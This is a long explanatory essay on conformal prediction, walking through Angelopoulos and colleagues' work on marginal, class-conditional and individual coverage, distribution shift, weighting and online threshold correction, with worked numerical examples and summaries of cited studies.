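# The limits of conformal guarantees and how Anastasios Angelopoulos treats them

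## What does a conformal guarantee promise?

Conformal prediction is a statistical procedure that turns a machine learning model's output into a set of answers that contains the true answer with a probability the user picks in advance, often 90%. An ordinary image classifier returns one label for a photograph of a squirrel. With conformal prediction, it might return "fox squirrel" alone for a clear photograph and half a dozen animals for a blurry one. When the answer is a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, the set is an interval. The procedure works with any existing model without changing it, and needs only some labelled data that the model did not see in training, typically several hundred to a thousand examples. The 90% guarantee is proven to hold however bad the model is.

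Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, trace conformal prediction to Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik, who developed it between 1996 and 1999, well before the current interest in it. Vovk had studied in Moscow under Andrey Kolmogorov, and remembers Kolmogorov telling him that the world contains finite sequences as well as infinite ones. The remark suits conformal prediction, because the guarantee holds for any number of examples and doesn't depend on the data growing without limit. In 2002 Vovk and Gammerman, with Harris Papadopoulos and Kostas Proedrou, added the fast version that most people now use. Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" a year later.

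Anastasios Angelopoulos began working on conformal prediction as a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley. He and Stephen Bates put a tutorial online in 2021 and published it in a journal in March 2023 under a shorter title, as Angelopoulos and Bates's *Conformal Prediction* (2023). It has become a standard introduction for people who work on machine learning. He has since written a textbook on the theory with Bates and the statistician Rina Foygel Barber. A 2026 draft is free to read online, and Cambridge University Press is to publish the book. He is now chief executive of Arena, which he co-founded, according to HumanX's *Anastasios Angelopoulos*, a speaker page for a conference in March 2027. Arena runs a crowdsourced leaderboard of AI models and sells evaluations, a business that had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena,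 the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*.

### How the procedure builds a set

The common version, split conformal prediction, starts from something the model already produces. A neural network classifier gives every label a softmax output, a number between 0 and 1, and the outputs for all the labels add up to 1. They look like probabilities, but they can be poor ones (a network can put 0.99 on a wrong label). So conformal prediction uses them only to rank the answers, and takes the error rate from fresh data. It goes like this:

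1. Choose a score function s(x, y), a number that is larger the worse answer y fits input x according to the model. For a classifier, one minus the softmax output of label y will do.
2. Take n labelled examples that the model never saw in training. This is the calibration set. For each example, compute the score of its correct answer.
3. Choose an error rate α, the share of misses to accept. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and pick out the one at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q̂; it is the threshold.
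4. For a new input x, return every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold: C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q̂}.

With 19 calibration examples and α = 0.1, which asks for 90% coverage, (19+1) × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.83, the set includes every label whose softmax output is at least 1 − 0.83 = 0.17. A photograph with 0.96 on "fox squirrel" yields a set of one label. A harder photograph, with 0.50 on "fox squirrel", 0.28 on "grey fox" and 0.10 on "marmot", yields a set of two. If the network spreads its outputs over a dozen animals and none reaches 0.17, the set is empty. Other score functions avoid this. One adds up the softmax outputs from the top label down to the correct one, and with a small adjustment its sets always contain at least one label.

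For numerical answers, the simplest score is the distance between the model's prediction and the truth. If the threshold is 3 degrees, every temperature forecast becomes an interval of plus or minus 3 degrees, whether the day is calm or stormy. Dividing the distance by an estimate of each forecast's uncertainty makes the intervals wider when that estimate is higher and narrower when it is lower.

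The "+1" in the third step matters a lot when calibration data are scarce. With 10 calibration examples, the obvious choice for 90% coverage would be the 9th smallest score, but a new example's score falls at or below that one with probability 9/11, or about 82%. The formula picks the 10th smallest instead, which raises the probability to 10/11, or about 91%. With 500 examples, the correction has little effect, since it only moves the choice from the 450th smallest score to the 451st.

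With very few calibration examples, the formula can point to a score that doesn't exist. For 8 scores and 90% coverage, 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there is no 9th score. The procedure then sets the threshold to infinity and returns every possible answer. The guarantee still holds, because a list of all diseases certainly includes the patient's. A finite threshold requires n to be at least 1/α − 1, which means 9 examples for 90% coverage, 99 for 99%, and 999 for 99.9%. At exactly that minimum, the threshold is the largest calibration score, so a single odd or mislabelled example can determine how big all the sets are. Using conformal prediction to protect against rare failures therefore takes many labelled examples, since the number needed grows as fast as the tolerated error rate shrinks.

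### Why the true answer lands inside

For a new input X with true answer Y, the guarantee is

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1).

People use the method because of the left-hand inequality. The right-hand one limits how far coverage can exceed the target. With 500 calibration examples and α = 0.1, coverage lies between 90% and about 90.2%.

The proof starts from the fourth step, by which the set contains the true answer exactly when that answer's score is no higher than the threshold. Suppose the new example's score is sorted with the 19 calibration scores, from lowest to highest. If the new example came about in the same way as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. The set misses the true answer only when the new score lands in 19th or 20th place. That has probability 2/20, so the set contains the true answer with probability 90%.

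In general, if k is the rank in the third step, the new score is at or below the k-th smallest calibration score with probability k/(n+1). Since k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, this probability is at least 1 − α. Rounding up adds less than 1 to k, so the probability is less than 1 − α + 1/(n+1), which is the upper bound.

The upper bound also requires that no two scores be equal. For example, if a score function gives every answer the same number, every answer ties with the threshold and enters the prediction set, so coverage is 100% whatever α is. Ties can only raise coverage, so the lower bound still holds. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that a user can break ties by adding a tiny amount of random noise to the scores, and that in practice people usually don't bother.

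The whole argument depends on the assumption that the new score is equally likely to take any place in the line. This holds if the calibration and test examples are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability distribution is the same in any order. Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable. Names drawn from a hat without replacement are too, even though each draw changes what remains for the next, so exchangeability is a weaker requirement than independence. Daily temperatures in sequence generally aren't exchangeable, because their order carries information: Tuesday's temperature is closer to Monday's than to that of a day last winter.

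The same assumption explains why the calibration examples have to be new to the model. A model usually fits its own training data too closely, so its scores on that data are too low, and the score of a new case will tend to rank near the top. The original form of the method, full conformal prediction, avoids this problem without setting data aside. It tries each possible answer for the new case in turn and refits the model each time with that case included, so it treats old and new examples the same way. Refitting a large neural network that many times would take an enormous amount of computation.

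The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the model. It doesn't require accurate softmax outputs or data that follow a particular distribution, which is why the literature calls the method "distribution-free". The result is remarkable for such a short proof, but its generality also causes problems.

### The claim about high-risk settings

Angelopoulos and Bates begin their tutorial by saying that black-box models are now routinely used in high-risk settings such as medical diagnostics, which demand "uncertainty quantification to avoid consequential model failures". They present conformal prediction as a rigorous and easy way to provide it. The method is rigorous in that a theorem guarantees the prediction sets' stated coverage when the data are exchangeable. The theorem does not establish whether this coverage prevents consequential failures.

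The probability P is marginal coverage, the probability that the prediction set contains the truth, averaged over calibration sets as well as test cases. If a thousand hospitals each collected their own calibration data, computed their own threshold and then diagnosed one patient, the prediction set would include the right diagnosis in about 900 of them. But a single hospital that keeps one threshold for years may have a long-run coverage rate somewhat below 90%, and its misses may fall mostly on one group of patients.

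A 90% coverage guarantee describes how often a procedure's sets contain the truth over many uses. A doctor looking at a set of three diagnoses for one patient can't conclude from the guarantee that there is a 90% chance the correct one is among them. A procedure with 90% coverage can produce both the empty set, as in the squirrel example, which has no chance of containing the truth, and the set of all possible answers, which is certain to contain it. The output also doesn't mark which sets have missed the truth.

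A conformal guarantee does not limit the size of the prediction sets. Angelopoulos and Bates tell an imagined sceptic that the guarantee holds even if the underlying model is arbitrarily bad, but that the sets are then useless. If the scores are random noise, each set is a random sample of the labels, large enough to include the true one at the required rate. In a task with 1,000 labels and 90% coverage, that means about 900 labels per set. They write that the sets' usefulness comes mainly from the score function, and so ultimately from the model. A hospital with a 90% coverage guarantee therefore has no assurance of how informative the sets will be. The guarantee also counts all misses equally, whether a set omits a cancer or a rash.

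The last gap is that the rank argument covers a new patient only if that patient could just as well have been one of the calibration patients. Suppose the hospital calibrates on last year's scans and then buys a different scanner or starts admitting people from another region. The new scores may then tend to rank high among the calibration scores, and the proof no longer limits how often the sets will miss. The software will still return sets that look the same as before, because none of the four steps checks whether a new case resembles the old ones.

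## Does 90% coverage hold for a particular system, group or person?

Critics object that average coverage is the wrong quantity to guarantee, since a real hospital has one calibration set and its doctors see patients one at a time. Statisticians can fix this for a single system with fairly little data. Fixing it for groups takes far more data, and fixing it for individuals is impossible without further assumptions.

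### One deployed system

A hospital's long-run coverage is the share of future patients whose true diagnosis scores no higher than the hospital's threshold. If the calibration patients happened to be easy cases, the threshold is too low, and the prediction sets will leave out the true diagnosis too often for as long as the hospital keeps that threshold.

The size of this effect follows an exact law, which Vovk introduced. Only the ranks of the scores matter, so one can replace each score by its percentile among all the scores the population would produce. The calibration set then amounts to n random numbers between 0 and 1, and the hospital's coverage equals the k-th smallest of them, where k is the rank that sets the threshold. If the examples are independent and no scores tie, this number follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1:

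coverage with the calibration set fixed ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l = ⌊(n+1)α⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. The mean is at least 1 − α, which is the marginal guarantee again. The variance is about α(1−α)/(n+2), so it takes four times as many examples to halve the spread. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 examples, coverage usually lands between 88% and 92%. With 100 examples, the range that holds 95% of the probability runs from about 84% to 95%. Angelopoulos and Bates accordingly advise that about 1,000 calibration examples are enough for most purposes.

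Many medical datasets are much smaller. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, object to the often-repeated point that the guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size. They argue that a clinic with a tiny set would have to recalibrate on fresh data again and again to benefit from that guarantee, which it won't do. They trained a classifier to distinguish nine types of tissue in colon images, then calibrated it many times on small samples. With 10 calibration images, 19% of the calibrations gave less than 85% coverage, although average coverage was above 90%. With 200 images, this shortfall disappeared.

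The Beta law predicts their numbers. For n = 10, the probability of coverage below 85% is 0.85 to the tenth power, or 19.7%, and for n = 200 it is between 1% and 2%. So the experiment is consistent with the theory in the tutorial, which states the law and recommends a much larger sample. But it shows that the phrase "valid for any sample size" is misleading on its own, and Kladny and colleagues are right that the phrase could give clinicians an "unwarranted sense of safety".

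A stricter threshold can turn the average guarantee into one about a single system. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) uses the Beta law to choose a threshold that gives at least 90% long-run coverage with a chosen confidence. For 95% confidence, the threshold is the 916th smallest score instead of the 901st with 1,000 examples, and the 96th instead of the 91st with 100. With fewer than 29 examples, even the largest score is too low, so the procedure has to return every answer. Kladny and colleagues say their criticism does not generally apply to learn-then-test and risk-controlling prediction sets, two related methods that Angelopoulos co-developed.

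The repair requires the examples to be independent, not just exchangeable. If the names of 11 patients are drawn from a hat and the first ten form the calibration set, only one patient can come next, so coverage given that calibration set is either 0% or 100%. The repair also fails for full conformal prediction, which refits the model for each candidate answer. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an admittedly contrived score function for which coverage falls to zero on roughly a fraction α of large training sets.

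### Groups and classes

A system can have exactly 90% coverage and still fail everyone in a group. In an extreme example from Angelopoulos and Bates, group A makes up 90% of the population and group B 10%, and the sets always contain the truth for A and never for B. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) imagine a more realistic case, in which a system reads CT scans of the head. Its sets contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time, but they only list common and fairly harmless conditions, such as "normal" and "concussion", so they never include the right diagnosis for a patient with bleeding inside the skull.

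The same problem occurs in a milder form in real data. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, Ding and colleagues measured 89.8% coverage overall, but coverage was 50.8% for water jugs and 99.2% for flamingos. They used one threshold for all the labels, while the classifier's scores for the correct answer were higher for some labels than for others.

The obvious remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group. For groups known in advance, such as age bands, the hospital sorts its calibration scores by band and runs the usual procedure within each one. Classes need a small change, because a new patient's true class is unknown. The procedure therefore checks each candidate diagnosis against its own threshold. For example, "haemorrhage" enters the set if its score is no higher than the threshold from past haemorrhages. The rank argument then applies within each group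 or class, so each has its own 90% guarantee.

This remedy needs a lot of data. The minimum of nine examples for 90% coverage now applies to each class, and a class with fewer is included in every prediction set. Even with ten calibration examples, a class's threshold is very unstable. By the Beta law, such a class has an 11% chance of long-run coverage below 80%, so about 107 of 1,000 such classes would be expected to fall that low. Applying the tutorial's advice of 1,000 examples to each of ImageNet's 1,000 labels would require a million labeled photographs for calibration alone.

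Ding and colleagues try a middle way, pooling classes whose scores have similar distributions. They use part of the calibration data to compute several percentiles of each class's scores, and group classes with similar percentiles using a standard clustering algorithm. They then use the rest of the calibration data to set one threshold per cluster. The table gives their ImageNet results with the simple softmax score. In each cell, the first number is the average distance between a class's coverage and 90%, in percentage points, and the second is the average number of labels in a prediction set.

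| Calibration examples per class (average) | One threshold for all | One per class | One per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2; 1.9 labels | 7.7; 354.4 labels | 4.9; 2.5 labels |
| 20 | 5.2; 1.9 labels | 5.4; 23.0 labels | 3.9; 2.7 labels |
| 50 | 5.3; 1.9 labels | 3.4; 5.1 labels | 3.1; 2.6 labels |
| 75 | 5.2; 1.9 labels | 2.8; 4.2 labels | 2.8; 2.7 labels |

With ten examples per class, separate thresholds for each class do worse than a single threshold, even at reducing the gap between each class's coverage and 90%. This is partly because coverage above 90% also counts as a gap, so a label that appears in every set, and therefore has 100% coverage, is ten points off. Clustering has the clearest advantage at 20 to 50 examples per class, where it narrows the gap considerably and adds less than one label to the average set.

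Clustering helps less when class sizes are very uneven. Ding and colleagues tested it on iNaturalist, a set of wildlife photographs that they sorted into 663 families of species. With an average of 50 examples per class, clustering reduced the gap only from 7.0 points to 5.7. Using a separate threshold for each class reduced it to 5.8, but the prediction sets averaged 149 labels, compared with 3.7 for clustering.

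Changing the score function also narrows the gap while keeping a single threshold. On ImageNet, a score that adds up softmax outputs from the top label down cuts the gap from 5.2 points to 2.6, but the average set grows to about 26 labels. A version that penalizes long sets cuts the gap to 3.0 points with an average of about five labels.

Clustering guarantees coverage for each cluster. For a single class, the guarantee weakens to 1 − α − ε, where ε is the largest difference between the score distributions of classes in the same cluster, and nobody knows ε in an application. The method also helps the rarest classes least, because a class with too few examples to cluster gets the threshold computed from all classes together, the same approach that failed the patient with the haemorrhage. Separate thresholds for each class would put that diagnosis in every set. This may well be the safer default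 for a rare and deadly condition, even if seeing the diagnosis in every set gives the doctor no information.

Ding and colleagues recommend a separate threshold for each class once the rarest class has about 100 examples, and a single threshold when most classes have fewer than ten. Researchers are still working on making the sets smaller while keeping a guarantee for every class. Shi, Ghosh and colleagues propose another algorithm for this in *Conformal Prediction for Class-wise Coverage via Augmented Label Rank Calibration*.

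Groups defined by personal traits pose another problem because everyone belongs to several. A hospital that wants 90% coverage for every combination of five ethnic groups, two sexes and eight age bands must calibrate 80 groups, some of which may contain only a handful of patients. Angelopoulos and colleagues point to newer methods that handle overlapping groups directly. But a patient can always ask about coverage for a narrower group, down to one that contains only that patient.

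### One person

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a doctor who tells a patient to expect a drug to lower their blood pressure by 10–15 mmHg. Under marginal coverage, statements like this could be right for 95% of the clinic's patients and wrong for every patient under 25. What the patient wants is conditional coverage given their own characteristics x:

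P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x.

If x takes only a few values, such as blood groups, separate thresholds achieve this. Exact weight or blood chemistry is different, because such inputs vary continuously and the calibration set will almost certainly contain nobody with the same values. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no method can then give a useful guarantee. Suppose a procedure, conformal or otherwise, achieves conditional coverage at every input for every possible distribution of the data. Then, whenever the inputs are continuous,

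P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α for every input x and every answer y.

"Every answer" includes absurd ones, such as a fall of 5,000 mmHg. When answers are numbers, the interval must be infinitely long with probability at least 1 − α. A method that used no data would do equally well by returning all numbers 90% of the time and the empty set otherwise. The original result is due to Vovk and to Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman.

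The proof works by hiding an exception where the data almost never reveal it. Pick any patient description x and any answer y, however silly. Take the true distribution P and mix in a tiny probability ε of drawing exactly the pair (x, y):

P′ = (1 − ε)P + ε · (point mass at (x, y)).

Under P, nobody has exactly the description x, because inputs are continuous. Under P′, everyone with that description has the answer y. The procedure is supposed to work for every distribution, including P′, so its set at x must contain y with probability at least 1 − α.

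But a sample of n patients from P′ includes the planted pair with probability at most nε. With 1,000 patients and ε of one in a billion, that is at most one in a million. Otherwise, the sample could equally have come from P, and the procedure must treat it the same way. So under P, the set at x also contains y with probability at least 1 − α − nε. Since ε can be as small as we like, this probability is at least 1 − α, and since y was arbitrary, the same bound holds for every answer.

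The theorem shows that a procedure that guarantees conditional coverage for every distribution must give such useless intervals whenever the inputs are continuous, even if the data are smooth and well behaved. A procedure can still perform well without that guarantee. In a chapter on this, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the model learns the true relation between inputs and answers, a suitable score function brings conditional coverage close to its target for most inputs. If the model is wrong, marginal coverage still holds. They therefore describe conformal prediction as something to use with a good model. This is a fair reply, but the patient's protection then depends on the model being right, and conformal prediction was supposed to work without that assumption.

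For some tasks, it isn't clear what coverage for a single case would mean. Ding and colleagues point out that a photograph of a dog always has the true label "dog". Once the photograph and the threshold are fixed, the set either contains "dog" or doesn't, and only a new calibration set could change that. They consider coverage by class a more natural aim for such tasks.

A weaker requirement is 90% coverage in every possible subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. Barber and colleagues begin with a crude way to meet it, which is to run ordinary conformal prediction at 99%. Misses then affect at most 1% of people, so even if they all fall within one subgroup of 10%, that subgroup still has 90% coverage. Barber and colleagues then prove that no distribution-free method can do essentially better.

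The guarantee must hold for every subgroup, including the tenth of people whose outcomes turn out furthest from the prediction. They count as a subgroup because, when inputs are continuous, each person has a unique description. The method must cover 90% of this tenth too, so it can miss only 1% of the population. If outcomes scatter around the prediction in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the best 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide. A lower bound on average length from Angelopoulos and colleagues implies that the subgroup guarantee requires at least 5.15, the width of a 99% interval. If the doctor's 10–15 mmHg were a 90% interval, it would widen to roughly 8.6–16.4. Protecting subgroups of 1% would take intervals about twice the original width.

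Barber and colleagues suggest a weaker guarantee that only has to hold for a limited family of subgroups, such as everyone within a certain distance of a given patient. A patient wants predictions to be accurate for similar people, and has little reason to care about a subgroup made up of unrelated people whose predictions happened to be wrong. Useful intervals are possible again under this weaker guarantee, though they become less useful as the family gets richer. Somebody still has to decide which patients count as similar.

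### Checking what no one can guarantee

Conformal prediction does not ensure that hard cases get larger sets, so users have to test whether they do. Angelopoulos and Bates call this property "non-negotiable in practical deployments" and offer two checks on fresh labelled data. For feature-stratified coverage, the user splits the examples by a characteristic such as age band or ethnicity, computes the coverage in each part and reports the lowest. Size-stratified coverage is calculated the same way, but with examples grouped by prediction set size. If sets with one label contain the truth only 75% of the time while large sets almost always do, the small sets understate the uncertainty. This second check doesn't require the user to guess in advance which groups matter.

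*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) shows on artificial data that both checks can miss a serious failure. Each example had eight inputs between −1 and 1. Only the first affected the answer, which became noisier as that input moved further from zero. Standard conformal prediction gave every example an interval of the same width. At 90% coverage overall, that implies almost complete coverage in the middle of the first input's range and only about 66% at the ends. For comparison, Braun and colleagues built ideal intervals with 90% coverage at every input.

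On 1,500 test examples, the feature check found 86.8% coverage in the worst group for the faulty intervals, only slightly lower than the 88.1% for the ideal ones. The size check had no groups to compare, because all the faulty intervals were equally wide. A third measure, which searches for the slice of the input space with the lowest coverage, made even the ideal intervals look faulty. It found 74% coverage for the faulty intervals but also 79% for the ideal ones, because a search through enough slices of eight-dimensional data will find one with low coverage by chance.

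For the feature check, Braun and colleagues formed the groups by clustering on all eight inputs, which blurred differences in the first input, the one that mattered. A user who had split the data by that input alone would very probably have noticed the problem. So the check works for someone who already suspects the right feature, as a hospital might with age or sex, but it is a weak way to search for unknown failures.

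They instead train a second model to predict, from the input alone, whether the prediction set will contain the truth. If coverage is 90% at every input, no such model can beat a constant forecast of 90% on examples it wasn't trained on, except by luck. If one does, coverage must vary with the input, and the size of its advantage gives a conservative estimate of how much. On the artificial data, the estimated average deviation from 90% was 9.1 points for the faulty intervals, close to the true 9.8, and about zero for the ideal ones. On eight real datasets, a fast off-the-shelf classifier detected about twice as much deviation as groups formed by clustering.

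A poor result on this test is good evidence of a problem, but a good result may only mean that the second model was too weak to find one. Braun and colleagues also suggest using the second model's output to estimate coverage for an individual, so a doctor might see "about 70%" beside one patient's set instead of the nominal 90%. That estimate would be more relevant to the patient than the marginal guarantee, but it is a model's prediction and comes with no guarantee.

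## What is left of the guarantee when deployment data differ from calibration data?

Every guarantee so far assumes that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. When they don't, coverage can fall far below its target while the prediction sets look much the same.

Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five standard classifiers to detect chronic kidney disease, using the records of 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India. Sixty of these patients served as the calibration set, with a coverage target of 90%. On 61 other patients from the same hospital, coverage ranged from 80% to 98%, depending on the classifier. On 97 patients from a hospital in Boston, it ranged from 21% to 25%.

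The failure was hard to see in the output. With two possible labels, a set could be empty, contain one label or contain both. In Boston, every set from the logistic regression contained exactly one label, compared with 93% of its sets in India, so the model looked more certain than before. Those labels were right for 23.7% of the patients, exactly the share who had the disease, as if the model had called everyone ill. The clearest warning came from another classifier, XGBoost, which returned an empty set for more than half of the Boston patients.

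Eniolade attributes the collapse to the difference between the populations, not to the conformal method itself. This is mathematically correct because the theorem applies only to exchangeable data, but a hospital relying on the sets would still not get the coverage it expected.

The size of the collapse is probably not typical. The Boston records are a demonstration sample for testing software, and Eniolade calls the exercise a stress test, not a validation. Only 24% of the Boston patients had the disease, against 62.5% in India. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing in Boston, so Eniolade filled them with typical values from the Indian patients. The models also ranked the Boston patients little better than chance, which is strange because a formula based on blood creatinine determined who counted as ill, and creatinine was one of the models' inputs. A mismatch in how the two hospitals recorded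 some other input may have contributed.

A milder shift can barely change average coverage and still greatly reduce it for some classes. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested three vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with a written description of each label. They calibrated on 25,000 ImageNet photographs, then switched to drawings of the same 1,000 kinds of object. With the score that adds up softmax outputs, overall coverage was still about 86%, but it was below 70% for 10–12% of the classes and zero for the worst. Chance doesn't explain these low values, because with 50 drawings per class, almost no class would measure below 70% if its true coverage were 90%.

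Overall coverage doesn't always hold up this well. On a collection of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, coverage was between 65% and 82% with the same score and between 29% and 45% with the simple softmax score.

Angelopoulos and his co-authors describe several remedies. They differ mainly in what the user has to know about the shift.

### Weighting for a known shift

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and answer stays the same. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a system that predicts diseases from MRI scans. Half of its calibration scans come from infants and half from adults, but after deployment only 5% of its patients are infants.

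Suppose the calibration set is half infants and half adults, and the threshold covers 98% of infants and 82% of adults, for an average of 90%. If 95% of cases in deployment are adults, coverage falls to 0.05 × 98% + 0.95 × 82%, or about 83%. If the two coverage rates were swapped, coverage would rise to about 97%, and the prediction sets would be larger than they need to be.

The remedy is to weight each calibration scan by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common its kind of input is in use than in the calibration set:

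w(x) = (probability of x in deployment) / (probability of x in calibration).

An infant's scan gets a weight of 0.05/0.50 = 0.1 and an adult's gets 0.95/0.50 = 1.9, so one adult counts as much as 19 infants. The procedure still sorts the scores, but it adds up weights instead of counting ranks. The threshold is the score at which the running sum reaches 90% of the total weight, including the new patient's. If all the weights are equal, this is ordinary conformal prediction. With the correct weights, coverage is again at least 90% for the new mix of patients.

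Weighting makes the calibration set less informative, because a few heavily weighted examples then determine most of the result. This loss is usually measured by the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². The tutorial omits the square in the numerator, evidently by mistake, since 1,000 equally weighted examples would then count as one. For 500 infants and 500 adults, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 1,810, so the 1,000 scans have an effective sample size of about 552.

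That loss is modest, but the opposite shift would cause a much larger one. If 5% of the calibration scans came from infants and the system moved to a children's hospital where 95% of patients are infants, 1,000 calibration scans would be only about as useful as 55 scans from the new hospital. If the calibration set came from a hospital that never scans infants, weighting could not help, because there would be no infant scores to weight.

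Angelopoulos and Bates acknowledge that the method addresses a "somewhat restricted case", known covariate shift, though they consider it quite practical. The example is convenient because a hospital knows its patients' ages. If the scans themselves have changed, someone has to estimate the likelihood ratio for whole images, and errors in that estimate can reduce coverage.

An exercise in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues considers a user who doesn't know the likelihood ratio between deployment and calibration inputs. The user lists all the ratios that seem possible, computes a threshold for each and uses the largest. This guarantees coverage as long as the true ratio is on the list. But if the list contains every possible ratio, the procedure guarantees coverage at every individual input, which makes the sets useless when inputs are continuous. So the user has to rule out some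 shifts in advance to get informative sets.

A similar correction, with weights that depend on the answer, works for label shift, in which the frequency of each answer changes but the cases with a given answer look the same as before. If the kidney patients had differed only in how common the disease was, the weights would have been 23.7/62.5 = 0.38 for the ill and 76.3/37.5 = 2.03 for the healthy. But the Boston records also lacked seven of the inputs, which changed the model's input data for patients with the same diagnosis, so the correction would have had no guarantee.

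Even with perfect weights, the restored guarantee applies only to average coverage across the new mix of patients. In the scan example, a system that covered 95% of adults and no infants would meet it.

### Discounting old data

Often the user knows only that the data change gradually. The tutorial's advice is then to give recent examples more weight, either with a rolling window or with weights that shrink by, say, 1% for each step into the past. A theorem limits how much coverage this can lose. Let εᵢ be the total variation distance between the source of calibration example i and the source of the new case. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any event, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. If the examples are independent and the user fixes weights between 0 and 1 in advance, then

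P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α − 2 Σ w̃ᵢεᵢ, where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1).

The proof compares the data before and after swapping the new case with calibration example i. If the data are exchangeable, the swap changes no probabilities. If the distributions of the two cases are εᵢ apart, the swap can change a probability by at most 2εᵢ. Coverage can therefore fall by at most the weighted average of these bounds.

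With 99 examples that all have weight 1, each w̃ᵢ is 1/100. If every distance is 0.01, the bound is 90% − 2 × 99 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 88%. If every distance is 0.05, it falls to about 80%. A distance of 0.05 is fairly small and could mean that one patient in twenty now comes from a group the hospital never used to see.

When data drift, a shorter calibration window can raise the coverage bound, but it also makes the threshold less stable. Suppose there is one example per day, and the distance grows by 0.001 with each day of age. With the last 999 days, the bound is below zero and therefore worthless. With the last 99 it is about 80%, and with the last 19 about 88%. But with only 19 examples, long-run coverage would vary from one calibration set to another with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points, even without drift.

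Nobody knows these distances in an application, as Angelopoulos and Bates acknowledge, so their own example has no formal bound. They predicted temperatures around the world, and joined two periods of data so that the errors changed abruptly at one point. When they set the threshold from a rolling window of recent scores, coverage recovered quickly from the change and settled near the target. A threshold based on all past scores did worse. This is good evidence that discounting old data helps, but the user has to guess how fast to discount it.

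Actual coverage can also be much better than the bound. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that only shifts in the scores matter, and that these can be small even when high-dimensional inputs such as images have changed a lot. But the size of this benefit, like the distances, is unknown in advance.

### Correcting the threshold after each miss

When the true answer arrives soon after each prediction, a method can adjust its threshold as it goes and needs no assumptions about how the data arise. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced this approach in 2021. In the version that the textbook presents, the threshold for the next case is

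qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(errₜ − α),

where errₜ is 1 if the last set missed the truth and 0 if it didn't, and η is a step size that the user picks. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and a hit lowers it by 0.005. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, and the threshold stays level only if one set in ten misses.

To see why long-run coverage follows, suppose that all scores lie between 0 and B. If the threshold rises above B, the next set includes every answer and can't miss, so the threshold falls. If it drops below 0, the next set is empty and is sure to miss, so the threshold rises. It therefore never strays more than one step outside the range from 0 to B. But the total change in the threshold after T cases is η times the number of misses in excess of αT. If the threshold can't wander far, the excess can't be large either:

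|share of misses − α| ≤ (B + η)/(ηT).

With B = 1 and η = 0.05, the right-hand side is 21/T. Over 1,000 cases, the share of misses must lie between 7.9% and 12.1%, even if an opponent picks the data to cause as many misses as possible. Over 100 cases, the bound allows a share of misses as high as 31%.

This is a strong result given how little it assumes, but it guarantees coverage only on average over time, not for the next patient. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) acknowledge in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* that guaranteeing coverage at a given time, without assumptions about the data, would require infinitely wide intervals.

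Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* that, with a fixed step size, the probability of covering the next case never converges, even when the data are perfectly stable. It keeps returning to, or arbitrarily near, both 0% and 100%. This happens because chance eventually produces a run of misses long enough to push the threshold to the top of its range, and a run of covered cases long enough to push it to the bottom.

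They recommend steps that shrink over time, in proportion to t^(−1/2−ε) for a small ε. If the data are independent draws from one source and the model settles down, coverage of the next case then approaches 90%. This guarantee therefore requires the stability that the user of an online method was trying to avoid assuming. Shrinking the steps also loosens the worst-case bound. With the step size t^(−0.6) from their experiments and B = 1, the bound after 1,000 cases is about 12.6 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the fixed step. They also suggest enlarging the steps again when the user suspects a sudden change, because small steps adapt to one slowly.

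Their experiment on electricity demand in New South Wales also shows how monitoring only average coverage over a moving window can mislead an operator into preferring the worse method. Over windows of 1,000 time points, the fixed step kept coverage closer to 90% than the shrinking step did, but it did this by overcorrecting. After several misses in a row, it returned an extremely wide interval that was certain to contain the true value. This brought average coverage back up, but the interval was useless as a forecast.

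The method can still help a lot, especially when it also learns from predictable errors. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani applied an extended version to four-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, made by the combined model that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used in its official communications. During ten weeks of the 2020–21 winter wave, the original model's 80% intervals missed eight times (20% coverage), while the conformal version's missed three times (70% coverage).

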